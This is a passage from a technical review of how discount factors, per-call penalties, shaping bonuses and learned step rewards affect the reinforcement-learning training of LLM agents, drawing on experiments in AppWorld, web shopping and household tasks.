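The most detailed experiment uses AppWorld, which has longer tasks. It simulates everyday apps in which an agent carries out a user's requests through tool calls, and automated checks determine whether the agent succeeded. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 models of three sizes on 90 of its tasks, with up to 50 turns per attempt, and tested them on 168 others. They trained every configuration three times.

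Ma and colleagues compared γ = 0.95 with γ = 1 for their own method, ProCredit, and for GiGPO, which Feng and colleagues introduced. ProCredit rewards each turn for the acceptance checks it newly satisfies. Ma and colleagues gave GiGPO the same step rewards and had it compare only turns at which the agent had passed the same checks. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, with the standard deviation over three runs. The last row is for plain group comparison of whole attempts, without step rewards.

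| Method | γ | 4B model | 9B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProCredit | 0.95 | 68.5 ± 2.5 | 68.2 ± 5.7 | 65.1 ± 7.4 |
| ProCredit | 1 | 71.5 ± 0.5 | 78.2 ± 2.6 | 78.7 ± 0.9 |
| GiGPO | 0.95 | 64.5 ± 3.8 | 69.8 ± 2.2 | 57.0 ± 3.3 |
| GiGPO | 1 | 64.7 ± 5.1 | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 74.4 ± 5.2 |
| GRPO | 1 | 66.3 ± 1.3 | 72.8 ± 1.0 | 75.0 ± 0.6 |

The discount made little difference for the smallest model. Removing it raised the model's score by 3 points with ProCredit, which is close to the variation between runs, and did not raise it with GiGPO. The larger models improved much more without the discount, by up to 13.5 points with ProCredit and 17 with GiGPO. With the discount, the 35B model scored lower than the 4B model under both methods, and the two larger models scored lower with ProCredit than with plain GRPO. The discount therefore lowered those two models' ProCredit scores by more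 than the step rewards had raised them.

The ProCredit runs varied more with a discount than without one, especially at 35B, where the standard deviation was 7.4 points instead of 0.9. This is contrary to the argument that a discount steadies the training signal, but GiGPO's runs had no such pattern.

The GiGPO results come close to a direct test of whether a coefficient transfers between tasks. Feng and colleagues used γ = 0.95 for shopping and household tasks and, according to Ma and colleagues, did not test other values. Ma and colleagues first ran the method in AppWorld with this default. For the 35B model, GiGPO did far worse than GRPO with the discount but about as well without it. The experiment shows that a value used with good results in shopping and household tasks was a bad choice in AppWorld, but it doesn't show that 0.95 was the best value for the original tasks.

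### Where the losses came from

Ma and colleagues also examined the training signal in 456 groups where all eight attempts at a task had succeeded. All the scores in such a group are equal, so comparing whole attempts gives no signal, and only the credit for individual turns can favour one attempt over another. At γ = 0.95, the shortest attempt had the highest average credit in 92% to 94% of the groups, depending on model size. When they recalculated the credit for the same attempts at γ = 1, the figure fell to between 5% and 16%. Picking an attempt at random would give 12.5%. Only the discount differed between the two calculations, so it alone created the preference for short attempts.

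The agents learned that preference. With the discount, ProCredit's attempts were 9% shorter than GRPO's for the 4B model and 20% shorter for the 9B model. Without it, they were about as long as GRPO's.

To see which tasks suffered, Ma and colleagues sorted the test tasks by how often the GRPO agents had solved them.

| Model | Tasks | Turns, γ = 1 | Turns, γ = 0.95 | Success, γ = 1 | Success, γ = 0.95 |
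|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Easy | 18.4 | 15.5 | 93.3% | 92.6% |
| 4B | Medium | 23.9 | 20.2 | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| 4B | Hard | 33.7 | 29.3 | 20.2% | 17.9% |
| 9B | Easy | 16.4 | 14.0 | 95.2% | 88.6% |
| 9B | Medium | 21.5 | 18.0 | 78.7% | 64.8% |
| 9B | Hard | 31.2 | 24.1 | 19.4% | 9.8% |

The discounted 4B agent saved three turns on easy tasks and lost less than one percentage point of success, which many users would find acceptable. The discounted 9B agent saved seven turns on hard tasks but succeeded half as often. Ma and colleagues conclude that the discount reduces success mainly on medium and hard tasks, because it removes turns that those tasks need. The results fit that conclusion fairly well, although the 9B agent also lost almost 7 points on easy tasks. But the cause can't be determined from the table, because an agent that has become worse for some other reason, and wrongly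 declares a task finished, will also take fewer turns.

Another experiment suggests that the preference for short successes is only part of the problem. They trained a version of ProCredit that applied the discount only in groups where every attempt succeeded. If that preference caused all the damage, this version should have done about as badly as the fully discounted one. Instead it completed 71.7%, 73.6% and 74.3% of tasks at the three sizes. For the 35B model, discounting these groups lowered the completion rate by about 4 percentage points, and extending the discount to groups with failures lowered it by another 9.

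One possible reason is that the discount weakens the credit for the opening turns of long successes. In a simplified example without step rewards, half of the attempts at a hard task succeed and every attempt takes 34 turns. ProCredit subtracts the average return of all turns in the group from each turn's return. Without a discount, every turn of a success has a return of 1 and the average is 0.5, so the difference is +0.5. At γ = 0.95, the first turn of a success has a return of 0.18 and the average is 0.24, so the difference is slightly negative, as it is for the next five turns. The comparison of whole attempts adds +1 to every turn of a success, so training still reinforces these opening turns, but only about half as strongly as the last turn. In a long task, the opening may be where the agent finds out what it has to do.

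It is unclear why the larger models lost more. They fail less often, so more of their groups should contain only successes, but most of the 35B model's loss came from groups with at least one failure.

### A discount between attempts

In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) varied the discount in three environments while keeping the model and training method the same. Their method, LaMer, gives an agent up to three attempts at a task, stopping at the first success. After a failure, the agent writes a reflection on what went wrong and starts again from the same position.

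LaMer applies one discount between turns within an attempt and another between attempts. Jiang and colleagues varied the second, which determines how much credit an action in the first attempt receives when a later attempt succeeds. At 0.6, the first attempt receives 36% of the value of a success on the third, and at 0.9 it receives 81%. A higher setting therefore gives the agent more reason to spend the first attempt gathering information.

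In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and in the simulated store, Qwen3-4B succeeded most often within three attempts when it was trained with a discount of around 0.6. In MineSweeper, where the player uses numerical clues to locate hidden mines, the best discount was around 0.9.

These values would be hard to predict from a description of the environments. MineSweeper hides most of the board, and a failed attempt reveals some of it, so exploration has an obvious use. But the store also hides most of what the agent needs to know, and the best discount for it was about the same as for Sokoban, which shows everything from the start.

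The results also show that the best discount for training may not be the one that matches the goal most closely. The evaluation counted a success on the third attempt as much as one on the first, so a discount of 1 between attempts would match it exactly. Yet 0.6 did better than higher values in two of the three environments. One explanation is that the result of a third attempt is weak evidence about the quality of an action in the first, so giving it less weight removes more noise than information.

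Judging by the success rates, the choice between discounts of 0.6 and 0.9 probably affected how well training worked more than which of the two agents' strategies it rewarded. In MineSweeper, the best agent with ordinary training succeeded 52% of the time on its first attempt and 55% within three. The LaMer agent succeeded 44% of the time on its first attempt and 74% within three. If a success on the second attempt is worth γ and one on the third γ², the LaMer agent has the higher value whenever γ exceeds about 0.36. In the store, the break-even point is about 0.33. Both discounts are well above these thresholds, so they rank the two agents the same way.

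### Too much exploration

A high γ can also do harm. Hua, Yue and Ren (2026), in *Learning to Explore*, built an agent that can try an action, look at the page it leads to, go back and then decide what to do. A learned model estimates how useful the agent's exploration plan and notes are for completing the task. The reward for exploring is the larger of two numbers:

- the estimated usefulness of what the agent already has
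- γ² times the estimated usefulness once the agent has added the new page to its notes

γ is squared because exploration delays the task by at least two steps, one to see the new page and one to use it. At the default γ of 0.9, a new page must raise the estimated usefulness by about 23% to be worth visiting. At 0.5 it must quadruple the estimate, and at 1 any improvement is enough.

Hua and colleagues varied the discount γ from 0.5 to 1.0. The agents explored more as γ rose, as the formula implies, but at the top of the range they collected irrelevant information and made worse decisions. Discounting limited this irrelevant exploration, although in AppWorld it made agents too hasty.

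The same discount of 0.9 was used for shopping, household chores, phone apps and desktop software, and the agents did well in all four. This is some evidence that a single value can work in several environments, but not that it is the best value for each. A learned estimate also does not necessarily get rid of hand-set numbers. In this design, the model learns how useful a page is, but a designer still decides how much a delay reduces that value.

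The harm from a discount also depends on which actions the algorithm compares. Exploratory actions come before the final decision, so a discount lowers their returns. Comparing them directly with later actions would make exploration look like a mistake. Hua and colleagues therefore compare actions taken from the same state only if the agent had visited that state the same number of times. When they removed this rule, exploration and success both rose at first and then collapsed.

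### How normalisation can blunt a discount

An algorithm's design can also limit how much the exact value of γ matters. Yao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Definition*, introduced GRAFT, a method that merges all attempts at a task into one graph whose nodes are states and whose links are actions. The final rewards spread backwards through the graph and shrink by a factor of γ at each link, which gives every state an estimated value V. The advantage of an action is then

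γ × V(next state) − V(current state)

At the default discount of γ = 0.99, a model with 1.5 billion parameters completed an average of 97.4% of household tasks and 82.3% of purchases over three runs.

GRAFT then compares each action with the others taken from the same state and divides the difference by their standard deviation. This should cancel much of the effect of changing γ, as with Chen and colleagues' 5-step and 20-step successes. With only two actions, γ matters only if it changes which one scores higher, as it did for the two routes through the insurance website. With more than two, it can also change the spacing between their scores.

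Discounting can still be harmful. If two actions both always lead to success, the faster one gets the full advantage at any γ below 1. GRAFT needs γ below 1 to guarantee that its value estimates converge, because agents can return to earlier states and create loops in the graph.

GRAFT has a second hand-set number, λ, which controls how much the advantages of later turns contribute to the credit for an earlier one. A later turn's weight is multiplied by γ × λ for each turn that separates the two. The researchers set λ to 0.95 for household chores, 0.8 for shopping and 0.6 for questions that require a search engine, so the weight falls by 6%, 21% and 41% per turn. They kept γ fixed across environments but chose another coefficient separately for each.

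### Comparing the experiments

Only Jiang and colleagues found different best values in different environments with the same model and method, and the discount they varied applies between attempts. The evidence that the best discount between turns depends on the environment comes from comparing separate studies. A γ of 0.95 was the best of four values for an assistant that takes about three steps, but it was harmful in AppWorld, where a medium task takes more than twenty turns. At that value, the first turn keeps about 90% of the final reward for the assistant and about a third in AppWorld. Task length could explain the difference, but the models, algorithms and rewards also differed. The TextWorld result doesn't fit that explanation well either, unless the discount applied to tokens.

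The algorithm clearly affects the size of the harm. In AppWorld, the same γ = 0.95 lowered the 35B model's score by about 4 points when it applied only to groups without failures and by 13.5 points when it applied to all groups. It is harder to tell whether ProCredit or GiGPO is more vulnerable, because ProCredit lost more with the 9B model, GiGPO lost more with the 35B model, and the scatter between runs is large enough to explain either difference.

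In every discount experiment, the researchers trained a new agent for each value of γ and tested it in the kind of environment it had trained in. Several groups also tested finished agents under changed conditions. Jiang and colleagues added boxes to Sokoban and mines to MineSweeper, and Hua and colleagues moved agents trained on phone apps to desktop software. Wang and Ammanabrolu tried agents trained on simple tasks on harder ones, Wu and colleagues used two public benchmarks, and Ma and colleagues included apps that were absent from training. But none of these tests compared agents that differed only in their discount. An agent that has learned to hurry might skip a confirmation page that a website adds after training, but no experiment here tested the same trained agent before and after such a change.

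## Fixed bonuses, penalties and weights

A discount shrinks the final reward the longer the agent takes. Many designers instead subtract a fixed amount for each tool call, add a small bonus for valid formatting, or weight one aim against another. Each of these numbers determines how much an event or aim counts relative to success at the task.

### The price of one more call

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for success and loses c for every tool call. If it succeeds with probability p after n calls, its expected reward is p − c·n, so one more call increases the expected reward only if it raises p by more than c. At c = 0.05, the call has to raise the probability of success by more than five percentage points.

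How much a call adds to the success rate depends on the environment. A shopping agent that buys sneakers after four calls might get the right pair 80% of the time, and 90% if it also checks that they are waterproof. In one store the details page has the answer, while in another the agent has to open three pages to find it.

| Store | Extra calls | Average reward without the check | Average reward with the check |
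|---|---|---|---|
| Answer on one page | 1 | 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 | 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65 |
| Answer spread over three pages | 3 | 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 | 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55 |

An agent learns to check if trained in the first store and to guess if trained in the second. Guessing is the right choice if each call really costs the user a twentieth of what the purchase is worth. If the designer picked 0.05 because it gave good results in the first store, the reward is over-specified.

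A flat penalty is harder on difficult tasks than a discount is. At γ = 0.95, an extra turn must add 4.2 percentage points to the success rate to be worthwhile when that rate is 80%, but only about 1 point when it is 20%. With a penalty of 0.05, the extra turn must add 5 points in both cases. Because the penalty also applies to failures, an attempt of n calls has a positive value only if the success rate p exceeds c·n, where c is the penalty per call. A four-call purchase therefore needs a success rate above 20%. Medium tasks in AppWorld take more than twenty turns, so with one call per turn even a guaranteed success would have a negative total reward, and the best policy would be to stop immediately.

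Bonuses, by contrast, encourage unnecessary calls. If every valid call earns 0.1, the best policy is to keep making valid calls until the last permitted turn and then buy. Designers usually prevent this by capping the total bonus, which adds another hand-set number.

As with a discount, normalisation makes the size of the penalty c irrelevant in groups where every attempt succeeds. A penalty of 0.001 pushes the agent towards fewer calls there as strongly as a penalty of 0.1.

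### Bonuses that leave the best policy alone

Some bonuses reward a step only because it leads to the goal, such as opening the right product page before making the right purchase. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses of this kind a designer can add without changing the best policy.

Their method gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which can express how promising the state looks. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is then

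F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For any choice of Φ, adding this bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever the environment's dynamics. The reason is that the potentials of the intermediate states cancel. Over an attempt that moves from state s₀ to state s_T in T turns, the discounted bonuses add up to

γ^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) is left. That amount is fixed before the agent acts, so it shifts the value of every policy equally.

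In the store, a designer might set Φ to 0.1 on the right product's page and 0 everywhere else. Without a discount, the agent gains 0.1 for opening the page and loses 0.1 for leaving it, whether it goes back or buys. With an ordinary bonus of 0.1 for opening the page, the agent loses nothing when it leaves. Within the store's 15-turn limit, it could open the page six times before buying and collect 0.6 instead of 0.1. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of added rewards to bonuses that lacked the potential form.

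They also proved that any bonus without this form makes a worse policy look best in some environment and task. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that potentials remain the only safe additions even when the designer has certain kinds of partial knowledge about the dynamics.

The theorem is therefore about changing environments. In a single known environment, many other bonuses are safe too, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies in a given task. The ordinary page-opening bonus would be harmless in a store that never let the agent go back, so a developer who tested it only there would miss the problem that appears in a store with a back button. A potential-based bonus is safe in both stores, so the developer doesn't have to know which one comes next. The converse, that any other bonus fails in some environment,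 is a weaker practical warning, because agents may never face that environment.

The guarantee has conditions that are easy to break in practice:

- **The final potential must be zero.** If the trainer cuts an attempt off on the right product's page without taking back the 0.1, the agent gains by being there when time runs out.
- **The bonus must use the same γ as training.** If the designer calculates the bonus with γ = 1 but trains at 0.95, opening and leaving the page earns a profit of 0.1 − 0.095 = 0.005.
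- **The potential must depend on the state alone.** Later work allows it to depend on the action and the time step as well, with suitable changes to the formula.

The theorem also doesn't cover how fast an agent learns. According to course slides from Brown University (2024), a badly chosen potential can waste exploration and slow training, though the best policy stays the same. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2023), in *A Reminder of its Brittleness*, studied a case of this in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. They rewarded agents for following written instructions and argued that such a reward can take the potential form. But their reward model also gave partial credit for behaviour that matched only part of an instruction. The added reward helped a basic algorithm that otherwise struggled to get through the rooms, but it slowed learning compared with an algorithm that already explored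 well.

When a language agent's trainer compares only whole attempts, a correctly built potential-based bonus has no effect. Every attempt in a group starts from the same state, so the bonus adds the same −Φ(s₀) to each, and subtracting the group's average removes it. The bonus can help only if the trainer gives separate credit to turns taken from different states. The ideal potential is then the reward the agent can still expect from each state. Designers can rarely write this down by hand, but a value function estimates it.

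The theorem is not a reason to avoid a penalty for something actually undesirable, because such a penalty is meant to change which policy is best.

### Scoring each turn by hand

Many designers skip potentials and simply reward the turns they consider good. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure*, did this for an agent that answers trivia questions in two turns. It first searches Wikipedia and then gives an answer. The reward has four parts:

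- up to 0.2 for a search call that runs properly
- up to 0.5 for a search that turns up the answer
- up to 0.2 for correct formatting
- 1 for a final answer that exactly matches the reference

Their method, MT-GRPO, compares the search rewards within a group to get an intermediate advantage I for each turn before the last. It compares the outcome rewards separately to get an outcome advantage O. With K turns, the advantage of turn k is

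A(k) = I(k) + α·I(k+1) + … + α^(K−k)·O

where α is a hand-set number from 0 to 1. In the two-turn task, the search receives I + α·O and the answer receives O.

They compared this with two other ways of training the same 7-billion-parameter model. An agent trained on outcome rewards alone stopped using the search tool and got no exact matches, which was worse than the untrained versions of the model (5% and 16%). Adding the search rewards to the final score raised exact matches to 33%, and crediting them to the search turn instead raised exact matches to 50%. The last two agents searched about equally well, so most of the gain from 33% to 50% came from better answers, whose credit no longer included the quality of the search.

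This is good evidence that hand-designed turn rewards can make training succeed where it fails without them. But the comparison used only one environment, with rewards written for it, and the method is hard to apply to longer tasks. Wei and colleagues note that every attempt in a group must have the same number of turns. MT-GRPO also samples a fresh set of actions at every turn before the last, so eight samples per turn over five turns would require 8⁴ = 4,096 attempts.

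Separate comparisons also make the relative weight of the rewards drift. If one of eight search calls fails to run properly and the searches don't otherwise differ, the failed call gets an intermediate advantage of about −2.6. If four fail, each failure gets −1. The penalty for a failed call therefore depends on how common failures are, which varies between environments and changes as the agent improves. *MTDrive* (2026), a method for multi-turn reasoning about driving, also compares rewards turn by turn, but each turn's reward is a weighted sum of two terms, and normalisation preserves the ratio between their weights.

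The main objection to turn rewards like these is that a designer has to write new ones for each environment. A bonus for a search that turns up the answer has no obvious counterpart when the task is to heat a mug. The bonus can mislead even in other search tasks. If a question asks where a film's director was born, a good first search finds the director's name but doesn't earn the 0.5 bonus.

Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* with two kinds of puzzle. In one, the model works out the price of a dish from a chain of statements about other prices. In the other, it decides whether a conclusion follows from a set of if-then rules. About half of the puzzles lack a premise the model needs, and the right response is to recognise this.

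They tried many ways of rewarding individual reasoning steps. They split the reasoning at sentences, line breaks or explicit markers, and scored the steps with a language-model judge, rules that matched intermediate values, or measures of the model's uncertainty. Some versions kept the step rewards separate from the outcome reward, and others combined the two with weights. None gave a useful training signal for any of three models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters. The rewards that did look plausible were "highly task-specific". For instance, a rule that compares an intermediate price with the correct one can't score a step in a logical argument that contains no price.

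Liu and colleagues report these attempts briefly and without scores, and their models reasoned in a single response without acting in an environment. The result still raises doubts about hand-designed step rewards, because the two puzzles are much more alike than a web store and a codebase. They eventually dropped step rewards and put one correct worked solution into every group, so that the model always had a success to learn from. With this method, their 1.7-billion-parameter model solved 99% of the price puzzles, while the model trained with ordinary group comparison answered "Unknown" every time.

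### A weight that doubled the number of steps

A weight between step scores and the final result can also change how an agent divides up its work. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained a process reward model to judge each step of a mathematical solution and then give a verdict on the whole. In one of their experiments, a correctly formatted solution received the reward

0.4·(k/n) + 0.6·y

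where k is the number of steps judged correct, n is the total number of steps, and y is 1 if the verdict is favourable and 0 otherwise.

The model being trained learned to break simple operations into many small steps. It solved one problem in 19 steps early in training and in 39 steps later, by spelling out basic arithmetic. The formula rewards this. If 2 of 19 steps are wrong, the step score is 17/19, or 0.89. Adding 20 trivial but correct steps raises it to 37/39, or 0.95, without fixing either mistake. The reward rises by only about 0.02, but when all the solutions in a group get the same verdict, the step score alone determines which ones training reinforces.

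This reward gave the lowest test accuracy of the four that Rahman and colleagues compared. The 40% weight alone does not explain the problem. Another of their methods had no such weight and used the step judgements only to decide which parts of a solution to reinforce, but it also produced ever longer solutions until they added a penalty on steps. A third divided each step's reward by the number of steps, which led the model to put its whole solution into a single step. A smaller weight would have reduced the incentive to add steps without removing it, because the fraction of correct steps is a poor measure of good reasoning. With an undiscounted potential-based bonus, splitting a step in two would earn nothing extra, since the potential in the middle cancels.

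These experiments show that, even with a learned judge of steps, results depend on the formula that turns its judgements into a reward. They used only mathematics problems, so they do not show that a weight suited to one environment fails in another. Some methods adjust such weights during training instead of fixing them in advance.

### How often to reward

Designers also choose how often an agent receives a reward. Wang and Ammanabrolu varied this in TextWorld, a text adventure generator, by using its built-in rewards for intermediate progress. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with two algorithms: PPO, which uses a critic, and RLOO, which compares each attempt with the average of the others.

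| Average steps per reward | Success with PPO | Success with RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| 10.2 (task completion only) | 41% | 35% |
| 2.9 | 29% | 55% |
| 1.2 | 58% | 55% |

The untrained model succeeded 29% of the time, so the middle setting gave RLOO its full improvement and PPO none. Wang and Ammanabrolu conclude that frequent rewards help but need tuning for each algorithm. The table supports the need for tuning better than the benefit of frequent rewards, since more frequent rewards made PPO worse before they made it better. With one success rate per setting, it is hard to tell how much of PPO's dip is chance.

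The effect was much larger in software repair. An agent trained on a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise scored 4.2%, compared with 4% for the untrained model. A reward equal to the share of tests passed raised the score to 22%. Rewards from two language models that wrote their own tests to judge the code led to scores of 7.2% and 9.3%.

The share of tests passed is a finer outcome reward, not a reward for individual turns, and it needs no hand-picked bonus. It still sets relative weights, because it counts every test equally, however much each one matters to the user. The comparison may also favour this reward, because Wang and Ammanabrolu say they report the share of tests passed for these tasks, so an agent trained on it should score well even if it completes few repairs. Its advantage over the model-written tests is still informative, since both rewards were meant to encourage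 working code. That advantage is one reason to measure progress with real checks where an environment has them.

### Rewards tuned to one way of training

The differences between PPO and RLOO are consistent with earlier grid experiments by Booth and colleagues, in which changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update, changed the ranking of rewards about as much as changing the discount did. The rankings at learning rates of 0.05 and 0.25 had a correlation of only 0.11.

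Changing the algorithm mattered just as much. Agents were trained with four algorithms on each of 107 rewards that experts had written. For five of the six pairs of algorithms, the correlation between the two rankings of the rewards was between −0.08 and 0.13. One reward led to about 232,000 time steps without hunger under one algorithm and 107 under another, and a large gap remained when the comparison was repeated 30 times. For two of the algorithms, the best of the 107 rewards was the plain measure of the task, with nothing added.

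The experts' own choices were similarly fragile. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easiest layout, 15 had earlier tried a reward that clearly beat their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms. One expert dropped a reward that scored 138,092 under one of these algorithms and submitted one that scored 1,031. Booth and colleagues count these 15 (68%) as having overfit their rewards. The test did not use the algorithm and settings that each expert had submitted, so it shows that the rewards did not transfer, but some may have been good choices for the experts' own set-ups.

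The rewards that failed when food and water were far apart did so mainly because of a more basic mistake. Most of the experts (83%) had rated how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate over time. A designer who judges a tool-call penalty of 0.05 by its size alone makes the same mistake, because twenty calls add up to a penalty as large as the reward for a success.

Later work has looked for ways to help designers choose weights. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners set eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. All of them saw pairs of landings, an expert's preference between the two, and the total reward that their current weights gave each landing. Six also saw a score from −1 to 1 for how well their weights agreed with the expert's preferences. The score evaluates the weights and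 the discount together, which is useful because the two interact strongly in the grid experiments.

Agents landed on the pad 63% of the time when trained on weights from the group with the score, and 20% of the time when trained on weights from the other group. The groups were small and results varied widely within them, so the true benefit could be much smaller or larger. Tuning was still laborious, as people made an average of 44 adjustments each with the score and 50 without it.

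Muslimani and colleagues therefore trained reward models directly on people's preferences, using a version of that score as the objective. In three simulated control tasks, including the lander, these models did at least as well as models trained with the standard objective. This method replaces the designer's weights with learned ones, but the preferences still come from examples in a particular environment.

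## How step rewards are learned

Hand-written bonuses for individual turns are hard to get right because a turn's worth depends on what happens afterwards. A more direct approach to estimating that worth is to run the agent from that turn many times and measure how often it succeeds. Most methods for learning step rewards use such records of attempts and outcomes, but they differ in how much data they need and what the resulting score means.

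### Averaging continuations

A *Monte Carlo estimate* takes a trajectory up to some turn, lets the agent finish the task m times from there, and averages the results:

score of turn t = (sum of the m outcome rewards) / m

Suppose the shopping agent is on the results page and can open either of two products. The trainer runs four continuations from each. A successful purchase takes two more turns after opening the right product and four after opening the wrong one.

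| Action | Successes | Score at γ = 1 | Score at γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the right product | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Open the wrong product | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The wrong click now scores lower because it makes failure more likely, not just because it came earlier. But four continuations give only a rough estimate, with a standard error of about 0.22 for each undiscounted score. Training a model on many such averages smooths out some of the noise, because similar pages come up in many tasks. The model can then score new turns without running continuations.

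*RRO* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses these averages to decide how many candidate actions to sample at each turn. The chance of success before an action is the average of the chances after each possible action, weighted by how often the agent takes each one. At least one action must therefore score at least as high as the previous turn did, and the trainer can stop sampling once it finds one. This guarantee holds for exact probabilities, but a small sample of actions with noisy scores may not contain such an action.

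Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRM*, organise the continuations as a tree. They first fine-tune a model with 8 billion parameters on a quarter of the expert trajectories for the online store, the simulated household and a text simulation of science experiments. This agent then explores about 12,000 other tasks without expert help. For each task, the procedure repeats four steps 40 times:

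1. **Select.** Starting from the first state, follow the branch with the highest value of V + 0.5·√(log N₀ / (1 + N)) until it ends. V is the branch's average reward, N is its number of visits, and N₀ is the number of visits to the state before it. The formula favours branches that have worked well or that the search has rarely tried.
2. **Expand.** Sample five next actions and merge any duplicates.
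3. **Roll out.** Let the agent finish the task once from each new state, always choosing its most likely output.
4. **Back up.** Add the results to the averages of all earlier states on the path.

One task can require up to 200 rollouts. Xia and colleagues discard states with fewer than three visits, then train a language model with a numerical output to predict the average outcome reward of each remaining state, minimising the squared error. Given the trajectory so far, the model returns an expected outcome reward, with no discount.

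The averages only approximate the agent's own success rates, because the search returns more often to branches that have worked. Suppose the first two rollouts from the results page end in one success and one failure, for an average of 0.5. If the search then returns to the successful branch and two more rollouts succeed there, the average rises to 0.75, although the agent is no more likely than before to open the right product. The size of this bias depends partly on the constant 0.5 in the selection formula, which a designer chose.

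AgentRM chooses among the agent's attempts or candidate actions when the agent is in use, and does not train the agent. In the three environments that supplied AgentRM's training data, choosing the best of five attempts raised the fine-tuned agent's score from 61.4 to 71.0 in the store, from 71.6 to 94.8 in the household and from 66.6 to 76.1 in the science tasks. Xia and colleagues also report gains in environments outside the training data.

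### Training the agent on the estimates

Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, uses Monte Carlo estimates as the reward for further training. The method, AgentPRM, needs no search tree. The current agent makes 10,000 complete attempts at household tasks. For every action a in state s, the trainer finds all attempts that contain this action after the same history and averages their discounted returns:

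Q(s, a) = average of r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …

Choudhury rescales these averages to between 0 and 1 and trains a process reward model to predict them. Two attempts rarely share a long history, so many of the averages come from a single attempt, and most of the smoothing comes from fitting the model.

The agent then learns to choose actions whose predicted scores are high after subtracting a penalty for departing from its previous version. The penalty is a hand-set weight β times the *KL divergence*, a measure of how much the two versions' output probabilities differ. It is included because the scores are reliable only for behaviour similar to that of the agent that produced the data. The updated agent makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats. Over three rounds, an agent with 3 billion parameters improved from 64.9% to 73.9%, 85.8% and 88.1% on household games outside its training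 set.

A learned score can be misleading even in the environment it was learned from. In one run, success peaked at 82% and fell to 70% after 400 training steps, while the learned score kept rising. The agent had learned behaviour that the reward model scored too highly. Choudhury tried training several reward models on different parts of the data, hoping their scores would diverge when this happened, but they all rose together.

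With only 10,000 attempts, the estimates were also noisy enough to damage an agent that started with reasonable skills. Its success rate dropped from 64% to 32% before recovering. Choudhury steadied the training by mixing in a score from a moderately good reference agent:

target = (1 − α)·Q + α·A

Here A is the advantage of an action under the reference agent's value function, which was trained on 70,000 attempts. With α = 0.5, the success rate rose steadily to 82%. This is strong evidence that the extra data helped, but α is one more coefficient for a designer to choose.

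### Promise and progress

*Temporal-difference learning* uses later predictions as part of the training target for earlier ones, so a prediction can be corrected before the final result is known. For example, if a model predicts a 30% chance of success after one turn and 80% two turns later, the first prediction was probably too low.

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) shows how closely the two approaches are related for single responses, where the only reward comes at the end. Without a discount, a Monte Carlo loss compares every prediction with the final reward, and a temporal-difference loss compares it with the next prediction. Both losses have the same ideal solution, which is the expected final reward given everything so far. Subtracting each prediction from the next gives the credit for each step. When a response listing Fibonacci numbers contained a 10 instead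 of an 8, the score dropped sharply at the 10.

Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, apply temporal-difference learning to language agents. (Their method has the same name as Choudhury's but is a different one.) They call the estimated chance of success after a turn its *promise*, and the change in that chance from the previous turn its *progress*. Let M(t) be the model's prediction for turn t and Q̂(t) its training target. The loss is

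½·(M(t) − Q̂(t))² + β·[(M(t) − M(t−1)) − (Q̂(t) − Q̂(t−1))]²

where β is a hand-set weight on progress. Suppose the targets for three turns are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.5. Predictions of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.6 are each off by 0.1, and so are predictions of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.6. The promise term rates them equally. The progress term prefers the first set, which gets the changes between turns exactly right, while the second doubles them. Both terms reach zero when every prediction matches its target, so β matters only because real models make errors.

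The targets come from the residuals

δ(t) = r(t) + γ·M(t) − M(t−1)

which measure how much better things look after turn t than before it. The target adds up the current and later residuals, with decreasing weights:

Q̂(t) = M(t−1) + δ(t) + γλ·δ(t+1) + (γλ)²·δ(t+2) + …

The hand-set λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much later turns count. In the six-turn sneaker purchase, suppose the model predicts 0.5 after the search, 0.3 after the wrong click, 0.5 after going back, and 0.8 after both the right click and the choice of size. The purchase then earns a reward of 1. With γ = 1 and λ = 1, later changes in the prediction count in full, so the target for the wrong click equals the final reward of 1. With λ = 0.5, the target is 0.49. A low λ limits the influence of one lucky ending but makes the target depend more on predictions that may be wrong.

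Xi and colleagues define promise as the undiscounted probability of success. But when the targets use a discount factor γ below 1, the predictions shrink as the distance to the goal grows, as a hand-discounted reward does.

Their approach avoids a questionable choice in some earlier Monte Carlo methods, which label an action 1 if *any* continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise. With four continuations, an action with a 25% chance of success gets a label of 1 about 68% of the time. With 16 continuations, it gets a 1 about 99% of the time, almost as often as an action that always succeeds. The number of continuations therefore affects the labels as well as the amount of computation.

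Xi and colleagues tested their model by using it to guide a search that kept eight candidate trajectories and tried eight next actions from each. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it reached 76.0% in the online store, compared with 54.5% for a model that learned promise alone. In a crafting game the scores were 56.7% and 44.3%, but in a grid world they were nearly equal, at 89.8% and 89.1%. The promise-only model's store score rose to 59.0% with a smaller search, probably because a wider search finds more actions that the model overrates.

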